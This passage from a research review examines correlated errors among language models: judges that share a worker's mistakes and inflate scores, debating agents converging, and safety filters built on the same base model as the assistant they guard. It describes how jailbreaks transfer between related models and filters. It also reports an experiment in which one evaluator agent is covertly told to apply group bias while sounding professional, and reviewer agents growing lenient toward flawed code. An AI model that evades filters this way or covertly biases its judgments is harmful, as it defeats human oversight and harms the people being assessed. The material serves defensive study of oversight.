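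Accurate models may share more errors because of which questions they still get wrong. They get easy questions with correct answer keys right, so the questions they miss include trick questions and ones with faulty keys. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they are most common where agreement is strongest.

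### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They call the measure CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

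The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For one question this is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The expected agreement is:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × m

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The first term is the chance that two unrelated models are both right, and the second is the chance that they both pick the same wrong option.

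For example, if both models give the right option an average probability of 70% on four-option questions, then c_exp = 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

Phi counts two different wrong answers as a shared failure, but CAPA counts them as a disagreement. CAPA is more relevant for a critic that solves the task again and compares results, because the critic still flags a mismatch when both answers are wrong but different.

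Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with those from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so the misleading questions that strong models still get wrong probably don't fully explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar later training contributes to it.

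A developer would ideally find dissimilar models before running them on the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to do this using ordinary chat responses. They compress two models' responses to the same prompt as one file, which shrinks more if the responses follow similar patterns. They then subtract the part of the reduction that the responses' length and mix of characters would predict.

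They did this for 38 models and 100 open-ended prompts, then checked the models' answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation, and it weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with better measures of meaning. The practical gain was also modest: groups of five models chosen for their dissimilarity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method is attractive because it needs no questions with known answers.

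### How shared errors inflate a score

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer. If the worker has made the same mistake, the judge passes it. If the worker is right where the judge is wrong, the judge fails a correct answer. The judged accuracy is therefore too high or too low depending on which happens more often:

Inflation = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, worker right)

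Suppose a judge would itself be right on 80 of 100 questions, and that unrelated models give the same answer on 60% of their shared errors while a close relative does so on 90%:

| Worker | Truly right | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 60 | 9.6 of 16 shared errors | 4 | 65.6 |
| Weaker, same family | 60 | 14.4 of 16 shared errors | 4 | 70.4 |
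| Stronger, unrelated | 90 | 4.8 of 8 shared errors | 12 | 82.8 |

The true gap of 30 points between the weaker and stronger unrelated models shrinks to about 17. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM when they used each developer's most accurate model as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. The judges compared only the chosen options, so a preference for familiar style, one cause of self-preference, could not have affected the scores.

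Goel and colleagues found a similar link when judges graded written answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The study used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% versus 41%).

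Across all models, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it scored was 0.84 on average. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues note that this does not establish a cause, because nobody can make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability. Still, the formula above shows how shared errors could produce the correlation, and it implies that choosing a judge from another company is not enough if the two models make the same mistakes.

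Shared errors also matter when judges act separately. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of them would get no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has fewer independent chances than there are models.

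### The best judge and the average judge

Kohli's results seem to contradict an influential earlier paper. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost.

Kohli attributes the difference to the baseline, saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average individual judge. A panel can easily beat its average member and still lose to its best one. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points above the average but only 0.2 above the best judge.

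The contrast is sharper when the members differ widely in ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, almost ten points above the average model (74.6%) but six below the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models grouped more by ability than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, grouped with Gemini rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

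At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot recover it. However, if 15 guessers answered four-option questions at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. Some shared failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received, and one offered the option "thirty percent (10%)".

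Chen found the same pattern in all 455 possible trios of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote did worse than its best member, by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 on easier questions. But a panel of correlated judges can still outperform its best member, as the panel in *SynthAVE* did.

The right baseline depends on whether the developer has enough labelled examples to identify the best judge. If so, using that judge alone may be both cheaper and more accurate than using a panel. Without labelled examples, a panel avoids the risk of relying on a poor judge.

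### Why consensus works better in mathematics

In Liu's experiments, a consensus of models from different families did much better than one model's majority answer on some sets of competition maths problems. The number of possible wrong answers helps explain why Kohli's panel gained so little. Suppose nine independent voters are each right 40% of the time on a question, and a random draw settles ties:

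| Wrong answers | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| Never the same | 94% |
| Two, equally popular | 49% |
| Only one | 27% |

The voters are equally accurate and equally independent in all three cases. Open-ended maths problems are closer to the first case, whereas MNLI has only two wrong labels per item and RewardBench only one wrong choice.

Common misconceptions reduce the number further. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that are both wrong agree 42% of the time, as they would if each question had only 2.4 equally popular wrong answers (1/0.42). Most of the questions have nine. On Helm, the equivalent is 1.7 instead of three.

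Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the same thing within single models, as the chance that two wrong answers to a question match. This chance ranged from 0.10 to 0.59 on open-ended maths and from 0.59 to 0.77 on multiple-choice questions. Switching on a model's reasoning mode raised it in all ten comparisons, so reasoning makes errors rarer but the remaining ones more uniform. Similarly, when Kohli's judges reasoned step by step before answering MNLI items, their average φ rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

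However, open-ended questions can leave a panel with no correct answer to vote for. Chen put 79 graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models with and without the answer options. Removing the options raised the number of questions that every model got wrong from zero to ten, probably because it removed the lucky guesses.

Most judges give verdicts such as pass or fail, so any two that are wrong about the same piece of work agree with each other. If the task has a short, definite answer, a developer can avoid this by having each panel member solve it and comparing the answers, as Liu did. A summary or a web page has no such answer, so the panel's value depends almost entirely on whether its members misjudge different pieces of work.

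## Teams of agents built from one model

The judges in Kohli's panel never saw one another's verdicts, but agents in a team usually read one another's work and revise their conclusions in response. Their errors can therefore coincide both because they share a model and because they have influenced one another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance" because agents with the same model and similar context tend to take similar actions, even when they have many to choose from. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another test, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. If one agent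 makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and often different models.

### The same agents together and alone

Measuring what discussion adds requires knowing how the same agents would behave without it. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave each of 25 agents running on the same small model an occupation and an initial opinion on a contested topic, such as abortion or immigration. In the group runs, the agents read other agents' latest replies and wrote new ones for ten rounds. In the solo runs, they started from the same first replies as in the group runs but then saw only their own previous text. A separate model rated each reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the study used the variance of these ratings to measure diversity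 of opinion.

The average variance in round 1 was 0.573. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of each group's loss also occurred in isolated agents.

| Who reads whom | Variance in round 10 | Loss since round 1 | Share of the loss also found in solo runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (solo) | 0.324 | 0.249 | – |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.075 | 0.498 | 50% |
| About six others, mostly neighbours on a ring | 0.165 | 0.408 | 61% |
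| Six or seven others, mostly in the same half of the group | 0.097 | 0.476 | 52% |

At least half of the loss therefore occurred without any discussion, and discussion added the rest. The groups ended less diverse than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons.

Nearly all of the solo agents' loss came between rounds 1 and 2, when their variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315 before leveling off. The prompts may explain some of this drop, because only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. The groups also had about two-thirds of their total loss by round 2, and Fadel and colleagues conclude that agents used as checks should give their judgments before they read one another's responses. The advice is sound, but the published averages suggest a different reason for it. Solo agents had most of that early loss too, and only about 15–27%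 of the extra loss from discussion had appeared by round 2.

Each group began with 12 agents on each side and one neutral agent. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those runs, all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. Averaging their initial opinions would have left everyone near the middle. The solo agents, by contrast, became more moderate on average.

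Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting diversity through prompts. The most effective one hid who wrote each argument, merged near-duplicate arguments, and asked each agent twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. An agent's recorded opinion changed only if both answers moved in the same direction. Agents whose opinions had stopped changing also had to answer a devil's advocate. With these measures, only five groups ended entirely on one side, but 91 of 108 still lost at least half of their variance by round 10. The measures typically delayed this loss by about one round.

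These questions have no right answers, so the experiment shows a loss of independence but can't show an increase in error. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Debate on questions with right answers

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on questions that can be graded. Three copies of one model answered each question, read one another's responses, and revised their answers. In the control, the copies revised their answers the same number of times without seeing the others' responses.

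After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, the three debating copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies that revised alone. By the formula for effective votes, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.90–0.97 with debate and 0.21–0.38 without it.

Three rounds of debate still made two of the three models tested 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on their initial answers. The third gained 0.5 points, which was statistically inconclusive. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after agents revised their answers alone. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group adopted the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Developers can use a split vote as a sign that an answer is doubtful, but debate removed many of these splits while correcting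 few of the underlying errors.

An agent's written reasons for changing its answer are weak evidence that it checked anything. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer immediately after reading the other agents' responses, before they could write any reasoning. Among agents that eventually changed their answer, 49–65% had already switched at that point, compared with 13–35% when agents revised alone.

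Larger teams had similar problems. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested ten copies of a small model on hard maths and science questions. Debate was no more accurate than having each copy revise its answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Agents conformed at a high rate even when each read only two others' answers.

### Conformity, polarization and inertia

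Debating copies have identical jobs, whereas agents in a working team usually have different ones. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams whose agents shared a model but differed in persona and objective:

| | Code generation | Hiring | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that give scores | Reviewers of security, efficiency, correctness and readability | Evaluators of subject knowledge, experience, impact and operational readiness | A pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist |
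| Other agents | A programmer that revises the code | None | A meta-reviewer, and an author who replies |
| Score | 1–5, readiness for use | 1–5, fit for the job | 1–10, acceptance |
| Material | 280 programming tasks that invite security flaws | 8,000 versions of 200 résumés | 1,950 submissions to a machine-learning conference |

Each team worked for five rounds. In every round, the agents gave a score and their reasons, and the system combined these into a shared state that they all read before the next round. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. They used nine models for code and seven for the other tasks.

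They use the word homogenization for agents' convergence on similar behaviour, and measure it in three ways. Let r̄ₜ be the team's average score in round t:

- **Conformity:** the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarization:** r̄ₜ moves closer to the nearest end of the scale.
- **Inertia:** the average changes less than it did in the previous round, so |r̄ₜ₊₂ − r̄ₜ₊₁| < |r̄ₜ₊₁ − r̄ₜ|.

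Suppose four reviewers score a program 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 3, 4, 4 and 5, and finally 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 to 0.19, which is conformity. The average rises from 3.5 to 4 to 4.25, approaching the top of the scale, which is polarization. The second increase in the average is half the first, which is inertia.

All three patterns appeared in all three tasks. In most teams, the variance fell by about half or more, and the average score moved less than a fifth as much in the last round as at the start. Polarization was weaker, at most half a point.

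None of these patterns proves that something went wrong, because reviewers should agree more, give higher scores and have less reason to change them if a programmer fixes the faults they point out. Ganesh and colleagues also compared rounds within a team rather than comparing teams against solo agents, so their figures don't separate the effect of discussion from the drift that Fadel and colleagues found in solo agents. The effects on the teams' decisions are more informative.

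Giving agents different personas doesn't reliably make their errors different. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the phi coefficient between the errors of three personas on one model across six datasets. It was 0.67 to 0.93 for an advocate and a domain expert. For the advocate and a sceptic, it ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another, so the same sceptical prompt could produce fairly separate errors or nearly the same ones.

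### Safer code with recurring flaws

The coding teams did improve security overall. The share of programs with vulnerabilities fell by up to 50% as the programmer revised its work in response to the reviewers. Ganesh and colleagues detected the flaws with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known vulnerability types, so these results do not depend on a language model's assessment.

They then looked only at programs that the reviewers had given an average score of at least 3, treating these as approved. Several kinds of vulnerability became more common among these programs over the five rounds. One was unsafe redirection, where a website sends visitors to an address taken from user input without checking it. This lets an attacker make a link to a trusted site that leads somewhere harmful. Another was log injection, where unfiltered input lets an attacker insert false entries into a program's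 records.

Ganesh and colleagues attribute the increase to both the programmer, which kept introducing these flaws, and the reviewers, which became more lenient. If reviewers become lenient enough, more flawed programs can pass review even when the programmer writes fewer of them. For example, suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a certain flaw in round 1 and the reviewers approve ten of them. If only 16 contain it by round 5 but the reviewers approve 14, four more flawed programs pass than in round 1.

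A reviewer that reads code only once can miss a flaw. In repeated rounds, every reviewer sees any earlier approval, which makes a later reversal less likely. Many of the same vulnerabilities grew more common across different models. Separate companies could therefore have the same weaknesses in unrelated programs, and an attacker could use one method against all of them.

### Bias that outlasts its source

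For the hiring task, the researchers made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. These details suggested the applicant's gender and ethnicity.

They then gave one evaluator hidden instructions for two rounds. The evaluator had to infer each applicant's group, read the same evidence more favourably for some groups than for others, and justify the score in purely professional terms. It also had to sound confident and avoid words such as "may" and "perhaps".

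The bias quickly spread to the other evaluators and persisted after the hidden instructions were gone. In a further test on one Qwen model, more bias remained when the instructions had lasted longer, and instructions in early rounds affected the final scores far more than the same instructions in later rounds.

The evaluators' reasons probably helped to spread the bias. In the debates that Batra and colleagues studied, an agent's reasoning influenced the others more than its answer alone did. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that persistently biased agents changed the opinions and wording of neutral ones. Once several evaluators have restated a biased argument in their own reports, correcting the agent that introduced it leaves those reports unchanged. A developer who discovers a faulty agent may therefore need to rerun the discussion from before that agent took part.

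The peer-review teams developed biases without any planted instructions. Average scores for different research areas moved further apart over the five rounds, and the same areas gained or lost with every model tested. Some areas may simply have had better papers in the sample, but that would explain a gap in the first round more easily than it would explain why the gap grew. The authors' replies added new information between rounds, so part of the growth could be legitimate.

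### New seeds and mixed models

Ganesh and colleagues found that these problems persisted when they changed the random seed or used a mix of models. Repeating a run with a new seed changed individual scores and some of the code, but the same trends returned because the seed doesn't change the model's systematic tendencies.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes how discussion can amplify such a tendency. Suppose agents repeatedly choose between A and B after seeing one another's choices. Let m be the average choice, from −1 if all choose B to +1 if all choose A. In a simplified form of the model:

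m in the next round = tanh((c × m + h) / T)

Here c is the total pull of the other agents' choices, h is the model's own preference for A, and T is the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. With c = 1.5, h = 0.1 and T = 1, about 55% of isolated agents would choose A. In a group, each round's majority for A strengthens the pull toward A in the next round, until about 95% choose A. Doubling the temperature weakens the effect of both the pull and the preference, and the share choosing A settles at about 60%.

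In Okawa's experiments, raising the temperature weakened biased consensus. This is compatible with the failure of new seeds, because a new seed draws another sample at the same level of randomness. However, *SLMJury* (2026) reports that varying the temperature between judges sometimes overturned correct verdicts.

The evidence on mixed models is less consistent. Ganesh and colleagues tried 16 mixed teams, and the harmful trends persisted in all three tasks. They attribute this to errors that model families share, which also limited Kohli's panel. But in code generation and peer review, they assigned models by role, so that one model wrote the code, for example, and another ran all four reviewers. Only the hiring teams had a different model for each evaluator, so the other two tasks provide little evidence about a mixed panel of reviewers.

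Okawa found a benefit from mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents. As the strength of a planted preference varied, the final consensus ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. The agents chose between two meaningless symbols and saw only one another's choices. When agents also exchange arguments, a weaker model can mislead a stronger one. In *SLMJury*, the best mixed-model panel of judges was right 84.5% of the time after debate, but its strongest member alone was right 87.8%.

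Agents don't always influence each other much. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of a small model on a grid, where each copy saw its four neighbours' yes-or-no states and chose its own. For all three models tested, the model's built-in preference explained far more of the agreement than the neighbours did. The agents saw no arguments, which may be why their neighbours had so little effect.

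Every team that Ganesh and colleagues tested pooled its work each round and sent it back to all the agents. The results may not apply to teams whose agents work in a chain, message one another privately, or give their verdicts without seeing anyone else's. The measures also cover only numerical scores, so agents could give the same score for quite different reasons, or different scores for the same mistaken reason.

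Fadel and colleagues' study offers a little evidence on how a group's structure affects its diversity. Groups in which every agent read every other agent ended less diverse than groups arranged in a ring. But groups split into halves lost almost as much diversity as the fully connected ones, although their agents read about as few others as agents in the ring did. The number of connections alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

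### When a check can rescue a group

Teams can correct a shared mistake by consulting a reliable source, such as a database, but the team may then undo the correction. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied this with a shared record of 16 entries that should all have contained the same value, 14 of which were wrong at the start. An ordinary update replaced a random entry with the majority value of three randomly drawn entries. A check replaced a random entry with the true value from the source.

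If a fraction x of the entries is wrong, an ordinary update writes a wrong value with probability 3x² − 2x³. This is larger than x when x is between one half and one, so the share of wrong entries tends to grow once they are the majority. The checks must bring x below one half for the record to recover, because ordinary updates then tend to reduce that share.

Each check lands on a wrong entry with probability x, the fraction of entries that are wrong, so K checks in a row reduce x to about (14/16) × e^(−K/16). Nine checks bring x just below one half, but the record is then so close to the tipping point that it recovers only 52% of the time. It needs 23 checks for a 95% chance of recovery.

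More than 16 checks are needed only because random checks often repeat an entry. Checking seven different entries would also bring the expected fraction of wrong entries below one half, and checking all 16 would correct the whole record. A system that can write to every entry at once needs to read the source only once.

Gupta then compared three schedules, each with 12 checks among 128 updates. The table shows the average share of entries that were wrong at the end, first calculated for a perfect majority rule and then measured with two language models making the ordinary updates. The models saw three entries and a warning that the entries could be wrong.

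| When the checks took place | Perfect majority rule | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 29.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Spread evenly | 69.2% | 59.7% | 42.4% |
| All at the end | 45.8% | 45.5% | 30.6% |

With the majority rule, evenly spread checks do worst because the group overwrites each correction before enough others arrive. In the version of the model for very large groups, steady checking breaks a wrong consensus only if checks make up more than one-ninth (11.1%) of all updates, and here they made up 9.4%. Checks at the end look more effective than they are because the measurement came before the group could undo the corrections.

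GPT-4.1 mini followed the majority almost perfectly, and its results ranked the schedules in the same order as the calculation. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority less closely and did worst with early checks. With only 18 runs per schedule, none of the four planned comparisons was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that early checks are better for language models.

Slow checks may cause problems of their own. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) analyses groups of agents that receive corrections after a delay, when their estimates may already have changed. In an exploratory test in which agents debated numerical estimates, their errors varied more when the delay was longer.

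Debate can remove the disagreements that a developer who can check only a few cases might use to choose them. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, 94–99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, so checking only the cases where agents still disagree would skip almost all of these groups. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) finds, on a synthetic benchmark, that checking unanimous decisions can help the most when the agents' shared evidence is misleading enough. A developer could identify the cases that began with a disagreement by recording the agents' answers before they read one another's, but this would still miss errors that every agent made from the start.

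## Safety filters that share a base model with the system they guard

A safety filter checks a user's requests to an AI assistant, the assistant's replies, or the actions the assistant is about to take, such as deleting a database, and blocks any that break its rules. The critics and judges described so far mostly had to deal with accidental errors, but a filter also has to deal with people who search for inputs it will miss.

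Many filters are language models, and an easy way to build one is to reuse the assistant's model. A developer can prompt that model to judge whether a message is harmful, or fine-tune it by training it further on examples labelled safe or harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents filters that the company fine-tuned from its own gpt-oss models. The filters in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) include Llama Guard 3, which is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1, and WildGuard, which is derived from Mistral-7B. A company that adds Llama Guard 3 to an assistant running on Llama 3.1 is therefore using the same base model for both, perhaps without having thought about it.

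A separate filter usually helps more than extra safety instructions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that safety instructions in the model's own prompt changed the scores of three leading models by less than half a point, while a separate guardrail raised the scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points. But McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, warn that if a filter runs on the same type of model as the assistant, one attack can compromise both. According to Fortune (2025), some security experts feared that the gpt-oss filters would give companies a false sense of security.

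### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Companies often use several filters. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common arrangement that checks the input, the output and the agent's actions, and adds that such layers rarely guarantee safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the mathematical argument for using several layers. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability m₁ × m₂ × … . In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), this product is one in ten billion.

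Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 25 in 10,000 harmful requests get past both. If the second filter instead misses 80% of what the first misses, 400 in 10,000 get past both, and the phi coefficient between their misses is 0.79. The second filter does as well as the first when tested alone, but in this case it catches only a fifth of what the first lets through.

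Even the 4% joint miss rate is an average over some set of requests, and an adversary can use requests from outside that set. Someone who finds one input that both filters miss can reuse it. In 100 separate random attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 22% if the joint miss rate is 0.25%, and 98% if it is 4%. An adversary who learns from failed attempts will do better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers, but says such methods are unlikely to be enough alone because they focus on preventing accidents.

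Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how far ordinary and adversarial results can differ. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and used automated searches to find ways past them. One safeguard was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of 300 once the search had adapted to it.

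The strongest safeguard tested was a separate filter model with 8 billion parameters. The first search succeeded on 74% of requests without any safeguard and on 3% with this filter. A second search, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded on 22% without a safeguard and on 19% with the filter. A developer who had run only the first search would have thought that almost nothing could get past the filter.

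They also found that overlap between two safeguards is hard to interpret. When the strong filter was excluded, pairs of safeguards had an average phi of 0.585, based on which harmful requests succeeded against each. But two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards had a phi of 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described.

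### How an attack on one model carries over to another

Transfer is the tendency of an input that misleads one model to mislead another. Researchers first saw it in image classifiers. Altering a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and the altered picture often fools other classifiers too. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

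Models may fail on the same inputs because they represent them in similar ways, so an input that exploits a flaw in one model's representation also works on another's. They may also learn the same misleading pattern from the same data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found such a pattern in nine filters. The filters whose training data had a known imbalance were the most affected, and two filters trained on a different dataset were consistently less affected.

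*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds that transfer can depend on whether an attack changes the input or the internal representation. It considers two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input affects both equally, but a change made directly to the internal representation may not. The representation change that most harms the first network has cos θ times as much effect on the second, where θ is the angle between the directions to which the two are most sensitive. With many dimensions, a random rotation usually makes that angle close to 90 degrees, so the change has almost no effect on the second network. A filter and an assistant usually read the same text, so an attack made through that text can transfer between them.

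Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how well jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse, transfer among 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models were, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal representation. They then divided the number of neighbour links found in both models by the number found in either. If the two models share half of each list, their similarity is 50/150, or one third.

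Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, although they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. Similarity also seems to cause transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them.

### Inheritance from a common base model

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a shared base model. The researchers took 75 small base models, three from each of 25 collections of pretraining data (the data used to produce a base model). They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They then recorded how often each of the 150 versions failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

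The last column shows how often the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked on the other, relative to how often they worked on the first.

| What the two models share | Correlation of weaknesses | Success of the best prompts on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Sharing a base model increased the overlap far more than sharing pretraining data did. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from the same random seed on other hardware, the new model was barely closer to the original than a model with a different seed. So the overlap comes from the trained weights, and the same data and seed are not enough to reproduce it.

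The correlation of 0.984 probably overstates the overlap between an assistant and its filter, because these models had identical safety training and the same task, while a filter learns to classify text. Switching to a different base model may not solve the problem, since the most effective prompts worked almost as often on models that shared neither data nor a pretraining run (last column). However, all of these models had the same safety training.

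Other work also suggests that fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities from their base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attacks optimised on a base model transfer better to its fine-tuned descendants than attacks optimised on unrelated models. In *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), attackers who knew only the public base model of an image classifier did nearly as well as attackers with full access to the finished classifier.

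Models from different companies can also come to share weaknesses if their developers train them on the same teacher's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues counted how many different attacks were needed to break every model in a group. For eight models from five providers, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after further training on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5%, so testing each model alone would have missed most of the change.

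### The software monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so someone writing a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, could be fairly sure what the next machine would be running. They pointed out that spare computers protect against random faults, but protection against an attack on a shared flaw requires computers of different kinds. A second filter built on the assistant's own model is much like a spare computer of the same kind.

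Some of the criticism concerned the sponsor, a trade association that had opposed Microsoft for years. *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) accepted the central claim but called the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". In a pair of magazine articles, Geer (*Monopoly Considered Harmful*, 2003) and Dave Aucsmith debated whether software monocultures exist at all. Computers with the same operating system can differ in version, settings and other software, just as a filter and an assistant built on the same base model differ in their later training.

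Another objection is that an organisation with several operating systems has more to maintain, and that an attacker who needs only one way in has more kinds of flaw to try. The point about attackers is weaker for filters in series, because an attacker has to get past all of them.

A single supplier can sometimes provide diversity. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to scramble code in Windows Vista so that attacks would spread less easily. Geer regarded the plan as "total vindication". A loose equivalent for language models is a new pretraining run on the same data. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the correlation from 0.984 to 0.811, but the best prompts kept 93% of their effect.

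### Layers that fail on different inputs

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026, not the Yang who described "confabulation consensus") compared adding a second model with adding a different kind of check. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text judged 560 actions that a filter should block. The table counts a referral to a human as a catch.

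| Two layers | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The last column is the number of independent layers that would miss as much as the real pair:

n = ln(P(both miss)) / ln(g)

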